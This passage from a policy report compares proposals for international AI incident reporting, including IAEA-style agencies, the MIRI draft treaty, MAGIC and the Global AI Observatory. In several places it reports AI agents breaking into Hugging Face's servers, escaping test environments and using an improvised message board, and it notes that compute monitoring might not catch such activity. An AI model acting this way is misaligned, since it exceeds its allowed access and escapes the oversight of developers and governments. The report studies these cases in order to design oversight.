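4. The first report is due within two days of discovery, whether or not it is complete. It names the model if known, and gives the time, the task the model was carrying out, the known harm, the countries affected, whether the event is still going on, and a contact person. It leaves out weights, code and training methods.
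5. The authority forwards the report without delay to the IAIO, to the developer's home state and to every state where harm occurred.
6. The developer's home state investigates. Affected states may each send a representative.
7. The home state sends a preliminary report within 30 days and publishes a final report within 12 months, leaving out details that would help others to repeat the harm.
8. The IAIO stores the findings in common categories and warns all members when the same fault could exist elsewhere.

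A design with these eight clauses would answer all six questions and be graded "specified". It would also keep the firewall, because companies would still deal only with national bodies.

The sixth clause departs from aviation practice. The country where a plane crashes has the wreckage, so it makes sense for that country to lead the investigation. An AI incident may harm people in many countries at once, and most of the evidence is in the developer's logs, so the developer's home state is the practical choice. But that state may want to protect a successful company. Annex 13 partly addresses the case of a country that neither investigates nor delegates the investigation. Another country involved may ask to take over, and if it gets no answer within 30 days, it should proceed with whatever information is available. However, ICAO notes that this does not necessarily give the second country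 access to evidence held in the first. That would be a bigger problem with AI, because a country without the logs might have almost nothing to investigate.

The licensing threshold in the second clause limits which incidents are reported to the IAIO, as weight does in aviation. The IAIO would not receive reports about every faulty chatbot, but it would also miss serious harm from smaller models. If near misses proved too numerous, the IAIO could collect reports of them only for the very largest models, just as ICAO collects incident data only for heavier aircraft.

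The trade bans would give the duty more force than most reporting rules have, but they could also encourage concealment. If a state's certificate depended on having few incidents, its government would have reason to hide them, as would a company that feared losing its licence. Certification should therefore depend on whether a state runs a working reporting system. A state that reported 50 incidents in a year could keep its certificate, while one with a large AI industry and no reports could expect an audit.

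## Agencies modelled on the IAEA

Unlike the IAIO, which would audit governments and leave companies to them, an agency modelled on the IAEA would also check companies and data centres itself. The idea spread in spring 2023, when OpenAI's cofounders called for an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed them, as Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. A 2025 proposal by Robinson, summarized in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), would have the United States and China negotiate immediately so that an initial International AI Agency (IAIA) could exist by 2028. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a summit in New Delhi that the world "urgently" needs something like the IAEA for AI, according to Just Security.

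AI proposals modelled on the IAEA mostly copy the inspections it is famous for. Separately, the agency receives reports of reactor accidents, faults at power stations and lost radioactive material, and this work looks like a promising model for incident monitoring.

### Safeguards and nuclear safety

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States declare what they have, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. One declaration, the physical inventory listing, gives the type, quantity, form and location of all the nuclear material at a facility. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) divides the agency's evidence into three streams: reports from states, data from the agency's fieldwork, and other information such as news reports and tips from one state about another. Analysts compare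 the streams and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

If a state appears to be breaking its commitments, the matter goes to the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors, which can refer it to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that the IAEA itself cannot punish anyone. The agency supplies information, and the Security Council decides on sanctions or force.

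The IAEA publishes nuclear safety standards, which aim to prevent accidents and limit the damage they cause. The standards do not bind states, although many rely on them when writing their own laws. According to *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021), the 1986 Chernobyl disaster revealed major weaknesses in this arrangement. A review group recommended better exchange of information, among other things, and governments turned some of the voluntary rules into treaties.

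### How states report nuclear accidents and incidents

The IAEA has four main channels for learning that something has gone wrong. Only the 1986 convention is binding.

| Channel | Who reports | What they report | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | The state responsible for the facility or activity | Accidents that could spread dangerous amounts of radioactive material to another country | "Forthwith", with updates |
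| International Reporting System for Operating Experience, run with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency | National coordinators | Events at nuclear power plants that hold lessons for others | After analysis, with no binding deadline |
| International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) | National officers | A severity rating for the event | Within about a day for the more serious events |
| Incident and Trafficking Database | National contact points | Theft, loss and smuggling of nuclear and other radioactive material | No binding deadline |

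The United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) runs to only a few pages. Its procedure works as follows:

1. An accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to. It may involve a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste store, a shipment, a medical source or a satellite's power supply. The duty to report begins if the release could cross a border and matter for safety in another country.
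2. The responsible state immediately tells the IAEA and the countries at risk what kind of accident it was, when it happened and where.
3. The IAEA immediately passes the notice on to its members, the other parties, any other country at risk and relevant international organizations.
4. The responsible state promptly sends further details. These include the facility, the cause, the make-up of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and any steps to protect the public.
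5. The state keeps sending updates, including when it expects the emergency to end, and answers questions from affected countries.

Under the Convention, states report only what they know at the time, and they may give an "assumed" cause if they have not established one. This resembles the initial report that Sidhu and colleagues recommend for AI incidents. Every state names a contact point that is available around the clock, and the IAEA has one too. The Convention would count as "specified" on the scale used here.

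The Convention does not require governments to report faults that operators stop before a release becomes likely, or accidents whose effects stay within one country, though states may report them voluntarily. Nor does it require an investigation or a final report, whereas ICAO's rules require both for air accidents.

The reporting system for operating experience covers some of what the Convention omits. National coordinators report power plant events that other operators could learn from, even if nobody was hurt. The reports explain causes and corrective measures, so they take longer to prepare than an emergency notice. Only participating countries can read them, which makes it easier to be frank.

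INES tells the public how serious an event was. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and level 0 is for events of no safety significance. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only events rated level 7. Countries rate their own events, so the rating is partly a political decision.

The Incident and Trafficking Database dates from 1995 and deals with security more than safety. Chesterman says its purpose is to help trace nuclear material "out of regulatory control".

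An AI agency could copy all four by setting up an emergency line between governments, a confidential archive of near misses, a public severity scale and a register of stolen models. Copying only the Convention would set the reporting threshold too high to cover most near misses, as California's law does.

### Belfield's International AI Agency

Few of the politicians and companies that first called for an IAEA for AI explained what it would do. Belfield (2024) tried to provide a plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His proposed agency, the IAIA, would have a dual mandate adapted from the IAEA's statute. It would promote the contribution of frontier AI to "peace, health and prosperity", and ensure as far as possible that nobody develops or deploys the technology in an unsafe or insecure way. The agency would therefore develop safeguards, carry out monitoring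 and inspections, and spread access to AI and its benefits.

Belfield's main premise is that progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power. If so, only five to ten companies need close supervision, and their work is hard to hide. He cites a projection that by 2030 the largest training run could need 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. He acknowledges that the plan would be much less compelling if progress came from better algorithms or if developers could spread training over many sites.

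The IAIA would differ from the IAIO by monitoring individual companies and computing clusters, though Belfield considers this a difference of degree. To enforce the IAIA's safeguards, members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would stop exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not meet them.

The agency would grow out of the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Belfield describes five phases.

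| Phase | What happens | What the agency or its forerunners would learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The institutes test a new generation of models | How far models could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how well they work on their own |
| 2 | The institutes form a network to share data and test together | Planned training dates, dangerous answers to test prompts, data on how models work internally |
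| 3 | Governments develop safeguards at AI summits | Scientific findings, companies' safety policies and the risk levels at which they would act |
| 4 | Monitoring of compliance begins | Whether companies keep their published promises, and what remote checks on computing show |
| 5 | Trial audits of data centres begin | Whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring features on chips |

In Phase 4, the agency would start by checking paperwork. Suppose a company's safety policy promises strong protection against theft once a model reaches a certain level of ability. The agency would check that the company had published the policy, compare it with national rules and other companies' policies, and find out from independent testers whether the protection was in place. It would also ask whether the company had notified the right government of a new model and let outsiders evaluate it. Later,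 remote checks would use cryptography to monitor computing without revealing the content of the work.

In phase 5, auditors would visit only the largest data centres and might inspect only chips or racks chosen at random, to protect trade secrets. Belfield expects this to take a long time. The IAEA agreed its model for inspections only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

Belfield's chapter on the agency does not mention incident reports, so the grade is "absent". Under this plan the agency would know a lot about what a model could do, when its developer planned to train it and whether the developer was keeping its commitments, but it could miss what the model had actually done. For example, a test might reveal that a model tends to break out of restricted environments, but the agency would not be told if a model had recently done so.

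This is partly because he wants governments to act before harm occurs. He criticizes older approaches that relied on evidence of harm or speculation about it, and argues that waiting for problems to appear after release is untenable when a model could cause serious damage or be stolen. That is a good reason to test models early, but incidents still matter because they show whether the tests covered the right risks. A diagram caption in his chapter on national regulation comes a little closer to incident monitoring by mentioning "deployment oversight for unexpected uses, capabilities and risks", but no phase of the international plan includes it.

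Confusion about the nuclear model may also have contributed. Belfield compares shared methods for testing AI with IAEA safeguards "for assessing nuclear safety". This merges safeguards and safety, which are separate systems, and the comparison leaves out the channels for reporting accidents, which belong to the safety system.

### Where an incident channel would fit

Phase 2 of Belfield's proposal has the most room for incident monitoring. Belfield's example of what institutes might tell each other is "Company X told us that they intend to begin training", followed by a date. The secure system used for such messages could also carry incident reports, such as a report that Company X's agents had escaped from a test. Belfield expects companies to prefer giving information once, in a standard form, and this would apply to incident reports too.

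Besides a message system, each country would need a law or binding agreement that said which events companies must report and how soon, because the institutes could forward only what companies told them. The institutes would also need a rule on which reports to send abroad. Governments could negotiate these points in phase 3, when they would already be discussing levels of unacceptable risk. Belfield suggests a permanent secretariat for the summits, partly to follow up on companies' promises, and it could also keep the records. In phase 4 the agency could check that companies were reporting.

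According to *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026), the network of institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and is developing shared approaches to measurement and evaluation. If the institutes also received incident reports, developers might be less open with their testers, especially if the testers could pass the reports to a regulator. Having a separate team within each institute handle the reports might reduce this problem.

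Membership is a harder problem. Belfield thinks an IAIA of American allies, without China, is more likely than a universal one, given rivalry, American controls on chip exports and fears of espionage. Such an agency would receive no official reports of accidents at Chinese developers. An incident channel could have wider membership than the rest of the agency, because a warning about a dangerous fault need not contain the secrets that an inspector might see. The 1986 Convention is an encouraging precedent, since China, Israel, Iran and both German states signed it, some with reservations. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

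Phase 5 offers another opportunity to detect incidents. Belfield's trial audits would examine chips, but he notes that the IAEA interviews scientists and employees as well as visiting sites. Interviews with engineers are more likely than chip inspections to reveal an accident that the company did not report.

### Chesterman's agency and AI emergencies

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, described an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in 2021, before the wave of proposals that followed ChatGPT. The agency would enforce a few global red lines, mainly bans on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control and on AI systems that nobody could control or contain. It would also have two jobs that are close to incident monitoring.

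One of the agency's jobs is to act as a clearinghouse for information about "rogue" AI systems, which he likens to the IAEA's trafficking database. He would require states to make sure that every AI system could be traced to an owner, operator or manufacturer, and he compares this to the transponders that identify aircraft in flight. Some systems would evade the rule, so investigators would need ways to find out who was behind them, which he calls challenging and perhaps impossible. Hugging Face could have used such a clearinghouse in July 2026, when it knew that an AI agent had broken in but not whose agent it was.

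The trafficking database is a shrewd choice because it deals with material that has already gone missing, so states have much less to disclose. They resisted an IAEA database of nuclear materials, as Chesterman mentions only in a footnote, because they feared exposing commercial information or being blamed if terrorists used material from their country. AI companies would probably also find it easier to report a stolen model than to register all their models.

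The agency's other job is to be a "focal point" for notices of emergencies that threaten harm across borders, and for coordinating the response. This role is modelled on the 1986 Convention. Chesterman argues that states already have a basic duty under general international law to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to other countries from activities under their control, and to notify the countries concerned if the harm occurs. He adds that notice of a catastrophe may come too late to help. A government also cannot give notice of an emergency that its own companies have not reported to it.

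He doubts that states would be quick to report an AI system out of control, especially if they might never be identified as its source. The Soviet Union tried to stay silent about Chernobyl, and failed partly because monitoring stations in Sweden detected the radiation. An AI agent emits nothing comparable, and the nearest equivalent is a victim noticing an intrusion, as Hugging Face did. An AI version of the Convention should therefore accept reports from victims as well as governments.

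Chesterman's 2021 design is graded "partly specified". States would have to report emergencies that threaten harm in another country. Chesterman does not say what a notice must contain or set a deadline, and "coordination of a response" is too vague to draft rules from. The reporting requirement also excludes most near misses.

The version he and the computer scientist Wendy Hall published in July 2026 is broader but vaguer. Their IAIA would maintain a global evidence base, help governments to regulate, and support common standards for "safety testing, model evaluation, incident reporting, and monitoring". It would also offer a trusted forum for sharing information about frontier risks. A coalition of willing states could start it without waiting for the United States and China.

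On a strict reading, this agency would help write incident-reporting standards but might never receive a report. The forum suggests that some information would reach it, so "named only" seems fair. The article does not specify who would report what, or when, and it omits the emergency contact point of 2021. A newspaper article has little space for such details, but the omission is a pity because Chesterman and Hall warn that the first AI crisis could be a cyberattack, and Hugging Face disclosed its breach ten days after they published.

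### What the wider literature borrows

Belfield and Chesterman might be unusual, but Hatz (2025) looked at a larger sample. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or policy. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for studies and reports in English, then followed up their references. She excluded works that mention the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, works that make no recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks, and arguments for extending existing treaties to particular military uses of AI.

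Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address:

- the early development of a powerful technology, such as the attempts to control the atomic bomb in the 1940s
- international security, including deterrence and arms races
- international institutions and agreements
- safety regulation within countries

Hatz covers the IAEA mainly under international institutions, where she names ten works that discuss it as a model. She finds nuclear models most prominent when authors want an institution to set safety standards, monitor compliance, apply safeguards or help with verification. She mentions incident reporting only under domestic regulation, citing one author, Ortega. Ortega examines how the nuclear and aviation industries report and investigate incidents, and suggests that AI developers decide in advance which events to report.

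This supports the suspicion that designers of international bodies borrow mainly from safeguards and standard-setting, but doesn't prove it, because Hatz did not count how often each function appears. Her review also includes Chesterman's 2021 article without mentioning his clearinghouse or emergency contact point, and other works in the sample may contain similar passages.

Seokki Cha's 2024 article, *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety*, draws lessons from the IAEA's nuclear safety regulations, according to its subtitle, whereas Belfield uses the term "safety" for a system based on the agency's inspections. Hatz counts Cha among those who see useful functions in the IAEA's experience, a group whose suggestions range from safety standards and technical research to safeguards and cooperation. Hatz also cites Cha on the limits of the comparison, since software is harder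 to monitor than nuclear material and private companies dominate AI. She does not connect the article with accident notification or incident reports.

Krawec's paper is useful for its detail. A former practitioner, she takes 24 tools that the IAEA's Department of Safeguards uses to evaluate states and looks for an AI counterpart to each. The IAEA's channels for reporting accidents are not safeguards tools, so the paper leaves them out. But it does suggest that developers could include incident reports, along with known cases of misuse, in voluntary public disclosures. Researchers could also collect news of incidents in a public database modelled on one that the IAEA uses to gather open sources. The IAEA refreshes its database twice a day, and analysts correct it by hand.

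Krawec considers the public database highly feasible because nobody would need permission from a government or a company to build it. She rates voluntary disclosure as moderately feasible and compulsory lists of data-centre hardware as least feasible, since the lists would require an international body with the power to demand them. But a database of public sources would have the same gap in coverage as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor had in the Hugging Face case. The IAEA's practice of comparing separate sources of evidence would be more valuable. An agency that held a victim's report and a developer's logs could match them within hours.

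*Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), by the lawyer Jianyun Huang, follows the same pattern. It proposes a treaty-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, building on an initiative that China announced in July 2025. From the IAEA, it singles out three safeguards: inspections, checks on the design of facilities and environmental sampling. It lists "operating incident-reporting mechanisms" among the organization's tasks but does not discuss them further, so the design counts as "named only".

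### Objections to the nuclear analogy

Critics have attacked the idea of an IAEA for AI since 2023, and Belfield replies to what he sees as their three main criticisms. One is that governments do not agree about the danger. Many states feared nuclear war by 1957, when the IAEA began work, whereas experts still dispute how dangerous frontier AI will become. Belfield answers that the leading states already agree it could pose serious national security problems. He concedes that scientists have no consensus on future models, but expects the institutes' tests to provide better evidence.

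Incident reports would help here too, because they record what models do outside planned tests. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) favours an agency inspired by the IPCC, the climate science panel, which would give governments fuller data for their discussions. Such an agency might be easier to agree on than inspections, but companies hold much of the data it would need, which is also a difficulty for Ho and colleagues' Commission.

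A more technical criticism is that AI is software, whereas IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of nuclear material. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an AI agency without equivalent methods would copy the IAEA's form but not its ability to find things out. Belfield replies that only the finished model is intangible, and that training it requires vast quantities of chips and electricity, which outsiders can monitor much as they monitor uranium enrichment.

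The reply is convincing for training runs but much less so for incidents. By the time a model causes harm, it may be running on ordinary servers, and the evidence is in logs that chip inspectors would not read. Belfield also co-wrote a 2024 paper on computing power. Hatz reports that it found no direct nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model's weights and warned that such releases could undermine controls on hardware. If a company's weights were stolen, an audit of its chips would show nothing wrong, so the company would have to report the theft.

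Some critics say that the IAEA has failed. Belfield responds that most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* cautions that the agency depends on the Security Council to act on what it finds. This weakness matters more for compliance than for incidents, because governments that are warned about a faulty model in time can protect themselves without a Security Council vote.

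The criticisms are therefore aimed largely at safeguards, and an agency could collect incident reports even if most of the criticisms were right. Nuclear history also suggests that governments might agree to such reports sooner than to inspections. The IAEA took thirteen years to produce its model inspection agreement, but it adopted the notification Convention five months after Chernobyl, and the treaty came into force a month later. Chesterman similarly expects that if states do not accept a duty to notify before the first true AI emergency, they will probably accept one soon after it.

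## Treaty bodies meant to limit or halt AI development

The agencies modelled on the IAEA would supervise companies as they continued to build more powerful models. A smaller group of proposals would make companies stop, through a treaty that forbids the most dangerous development and an international body strong enough to enforce the ban. These proposals are based on the view that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to control it.

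The most detailed of these designs would let foreign inspectors examine every line of a company's training code, but it does not require anyone to tell them when a model has caused harm. A body with that much power could easily demand such reports.

### Compute caps and emergency shutdowns

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing power. States would also develop and test emergency response plans, set up new communication channels, protect whistleblowers and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the treaty. An incident scheme needs most of these measures, but it also needs a duty to report incidents, which is not among them.

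In October 2024 Miotti and several co-authors published a much longer plan, *A Narrow Path*. It aims to keep the world free of superintelligence for at least 20 years, through coordination between countries rather than action by one of them. The plan begins with a moratorium on the most powerful models. Later phases would build a stable international system, with an International AI Safety Commission, and then develop transformative AI safely. During the moratorium, policies would have to satisfy four conditions:

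- no AI improves other AIs
- no AI can break out of its environment
- no AI is "unbounded", meaning that nobody can establish its limits in advance
- AI systems stay below superhuman ability at general tasks

Incident reports would be useful evidence on at least the second condition. Tests can suggest that a model is unable to escape, but a report that it has escaped shows that the tests were wrong.

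Under *A Narrow Path*, authorities would call on the developer, or the company supplying the computing power, to shut down a model in an emergency. A reader who commented on the online summary worried that firms would hesitate because a shutdown costs them money, and suggested giving the regulator control of the shutdown mechanism. Whoever controls it must first learn of the emergency, which took OpenAI days in the Hugging Face case.

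Miotti now runs the campaign group ControlAI and still argues for a ban, most recently in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

### The 2025 draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley, has gone furthest in drafting an actual treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles, nearly all with commentary. The agreement would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using current AI. It defines superintelligence as AI so capable that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

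The United States and China would lead as the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. It would have divisions for tracking chips, checking how owners use them, controlling research, gathering information and testing models, but none that handles incidents.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² operations | No oversight |
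| Training a new model | Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Report beforehand, approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

These limits are strict. Training becomes illegal at 10²⁴ operations, the point at which the IAIO proposal suggested requiring developers to have a licence. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as many operations.

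The limit on chips supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore exceed the lower threshold, but a banned training run would be impractically slow. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need more study. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, uses the same numbers.

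The technical body would receive more information from developers than any institution covered so far. Before a training run in the middle band, it would get:

- all the training code
- supervised access to all the training data
- an estimate of the number of operations

American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only methods on an approved list. During the run, the developer would report changes to the procedure and hand over intermediate versions of the model on request. The technical body could pause the run if it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

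States would also register their larger chip clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. States would announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days in advance. Data-centre operators might have to declare what computations their chips were running, and the technical body could rerun some of them to check whether the results matched.

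All this is compliance monitoring, and almost none of it concerns what a model does after training.

### Clauses on unplanned events

Some articles do deal with events that nobody planned.

| Event | Who reports | Deadline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state discovers a training run above the thresholds | That state | None | The state halts the run |
| Someone makes a restricted research discovery by accident | A national agency passes on the report | None | Containment of the discovery |
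| An insider learns of a violation or a serious risk of extinction | The insider, anonymously if preferred | None | Possibly an inspection |
| A state moves chips in an emergency | That state | "As soon as practicable" | The technical body checks the transfer |
| A state suspects another of breaking the rules | The suspicious state | The other state acknowledges within 36 hours and explains within five days | The Council can step in |

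The clause on accidental discoveries comes closest to incident monitoring. Each country would set up secure systems for "reporting and containment of inadvertent discoveries". For example, a team working on medical AI might accidentally find a way to train general-purpose models with a tenth of the usual computing power. This would resemble a near miss, because nobody has been hurt, but if the method spread, people could build dangerous models with too few chips to attract attention.

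Scher and colleagues suggest some templates for these systems, including the US Department of Energy's Occurrence Reporting and Processing System, which the department's laboratories and nuclear sites use to report accidents and other safety events. The draft applies this template only to the reporting of dangerous ideas. It has no equivalent system for developers to report that a model has stolen data or shut down a power station.

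The whistleblower article bans retaliation, cancels any non-disclosure agreement that would prevent a report, and offers asylum to insiders and their families. It covers reports of violations of the agreement and of "other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction". It would protect an engineer who reported a secret data centre, but would be less help to one who noticed something odd in a permitted project. For example, few of the OpenAI staff who saw an agent using an improvised message board in May 2026 would have described it as an extinction risk.

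The technical body could also test models trained within the limits, mainly to decide whether the thresholds need changing. Scher and colleagues mention looking for "unexpected AI behavior" in these tests. Governments might get a summary of the results, but the details would stay secret unless the technical body's director-general thought sharing them might be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction.

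The draft agreement rates "absent" on the six questions. Its clause on accidental discoveries identifies a trigger, a reporter and a follow-up, which is an argument for "partly specified", but the clause covers research results rather than the conduct of AI systems. An appendix advises governments to "develop scenario-based incident response capabilities" and to arrange confidential information-sharing between AI companies and officials. It lists both as domestic measures and gives the international body no part in either.

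### The argument that prevention is enough

A treaty like this may not need incident reports. Scher and colleagues don't say so, but their reasons for acting early suggest it. If the first accident with a superintelligence could kill everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. Developers cannot reliably predict when a new model will become dangerous, so the rules have to apply before training begins. If the ban works, nobody will build the models that could cause a catastrophe, and the remaining accidents would be the familiar kind, which national regulators can handle.

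Reading reports about faulty chatbots would also take officials away from the technical body's worldwide search for hidden chips. Incident reports could have their own treaty. Scher and colleagues expect governments to divide the draft among several agreements, as they did with nuclear weapons. The nuclear precedent supports handling incident reports separately, since states accepted the IAEA's safeguards long before they agreed to notify one another of reactor accidents.

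This reasoning is persuasive about superintelligence, but much less so about the AI systems the treaty would still allow, including those that already exist.

The agreement would let people keep running models trained before it took effect. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these, so nobody could recall them.

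In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by being used. They accepted that if using a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would need more invasive measures to control use as well as training. The Hugging Face breach happened less than a year later. If such a treaty had been signed the week after the breach, it would have banned larger successors to the models involved but allowed those models to keep running in monitored data centres.

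The monitoring might not have revealed a second breach either, because it is designed to distinguish training a model from running one. One proposed method is to slow the connections between chips so that they can run a model but cannot easily train one. Agents breaking into another company's servers would count as running a model, and, observed from outside the data centre's chips, they would look much like agents fixing software.

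Old models can also become more capable. The draft's definition of training excludes better prompting because prompting doesn't change a model's weights. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to watch for new prompting methods that greatly improve old models. The body's own tests might find some of these methods, but users would probably find others first, and the body would learn of some of those only because something had gone wrong.

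Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities directly, but no one can predict a model's abilities before training it, so a limit on training operations serves as a substitute. This substitute becomes less effective as training methods improve. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have required 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations at the start. According to MIRI, developers had trained only about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025.

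The research ban is meant to prevent this, though the drafters expect some progress despite it. Harm caused by a permitted model would be a strong sign that a threshold was too high. The director-general can tighten the thresholds immediately when waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The draft provides no equally quick way for the director-general to learn of the harm.

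The technical body could also exempt some training runs from the upper limit, for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. It would oversee the training of these models, but the draft doesn't require their developers to report crashes or misdiagnoses to it.

### Accidents inside an approved project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would give one international institution the sole right to train models above a certain amount of computing power, with a global moratorium for everyone else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Leading experts would work together in one secure facility. Outside developers might have to disclose their large training runs for an international audit.

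MAGIC would develop the models itself, so it would hold its own incident records and no company could withhold them. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) proposes securing it with closed-off buildings, an isolated network, staff clearances and regular vulnerability tests. Most failures on an isolated network would harm nobody outside, so the records would consist largely of near misses.

But someone outside the facility would need to see those records. *Taking control* promises "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI, which would be difficult if member governments learned about failures only when the consortium chose to report them. Its managers would have a reason not to report them, since a serious accident could end the only project of its kind in the world. MAGIC would be the developer, the safety laboratory and the holder of the records, so it would need independent investigators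 even more than civil aviation does.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) offers a partial solution, designed for a government-led project. The project would report at regular intervals, whenever it scaled up its computing power past set thresholds, and whenever staff detected concerning capabilities. Staff would have emergency protocols, a formal way to dissent and stronger whistleblower protections. MAGIC's members could adopt the same rules and receive the reports directly. They should also add breaches of security or control to the triggers, because a model with no new abilities can still escape through a badly configured network.

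Opponents of giving any project such an exemption argue that if the limit is low enough to be safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own critical projects, and if it is too high for anyone to be sure it is safe, MAGIC shouldn't exceed it either. Miotti's 2023 treaty doesn't mention the exemption, and the MIRI draft rejects the idea that an international project could safely go ahead now.

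Even so, the MIRI draft might eventually lead to something similar. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the ban, including a globally monitored development project and a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Governments could hardly assess that record without knowing how often alignment had failed in the systems still in use, so incident reports collected during the halt would be part of the evidence for ending it.

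### A pause that depends on evidence

The prevention argument hardly applies to the conditional AI safety treaty, which would allow dangerous development until someone decided that the risk was too great. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a threshold of computing power above which developers would face close oversight. A network of AI safety institutes would supervise auditors, who would examine the developers' models, information security and governance.

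Under the treaty described in Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the institutes would also determine when AI's risks, including loss of control, have become unacceptable, which would trigger a pause. Audits can inform this difficult judgement by showing that a developer has sensible safeguards, but a history of escapes, thefts and near misses shows how often those safeguards fail. The institutes ought to know if one of two companies that passed the same audit had lost control of its agents three times that year.

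The treaty's structure would make that easy to arrange. The governance audit could check that a company keeps an incident register and reports serious incidents to its national institute. The network could agree that certain events, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control, would automatically trigger a review of whether to pause. Agreed triggers would also protect the institutes from accusations of acting on a hunch, which matters when a pause could cost a company billions.

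### The risk of reporting to a powerful body

Strong enforcement powers can discourage states from reporting accidents. Under the MIRI draft, a state that broke the agreement could lose its AI hardware or face sanctions. If there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, other states could sabotage its data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. A government whose leading company had just lost control of a model would think carefully before sending the details to its main rival. The draft guarantees that the rival would see them, since the technical body "does not filter or withhold information" from the United States or China.

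A treaty that relies on the threat of force cannot separate accident investigation from blame as fully as aviation does, because some accidents will also be treaty violations. It could still protect a state from punishment for an accident in a permitted activity, but only if the state reported the accident promptly and cooperated with the investigation.

Staying silent about an accident would also be risky under such a treaty, because an intelligence service that noticed AI agents attacking networks from a rival's data centre might conclude that the rival had a secret project. A prompt notice that a permitted model had escaped could prevent a disastrous response, if the other side could check it. Scher and colleagues suggest that, in the early stages of working towards a treaty, the two powers exchange confidential yearly accounts of their most consequential AI systems and give advance notice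 of major training runs, partly so that neither mistakes rapid progress for aggression. Accident notices would fit alongside these exchanges, and the draft's timetable for disputes, with an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days, would suit them reasonably well.

Governments might want incident reports even before there is a treaty to enforce. MIRI names "an alarming crisis or near miss" as one of the developments that could persuade states to adopt its agreement. Governments would probably notice a crisis, but without reports they might not hear of a near miss at a company's own test site.

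## The Global AI Observatory

Unlike a treaty body, the Global AI Observatory (GAIO) would have no inspectors and no power to forbid anything. Its first listed task is a global database of AI incidents. In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues presented the observatory as a step the world could agree on at once. They argued that more serious regulation would have to wait for it, because governments cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand.

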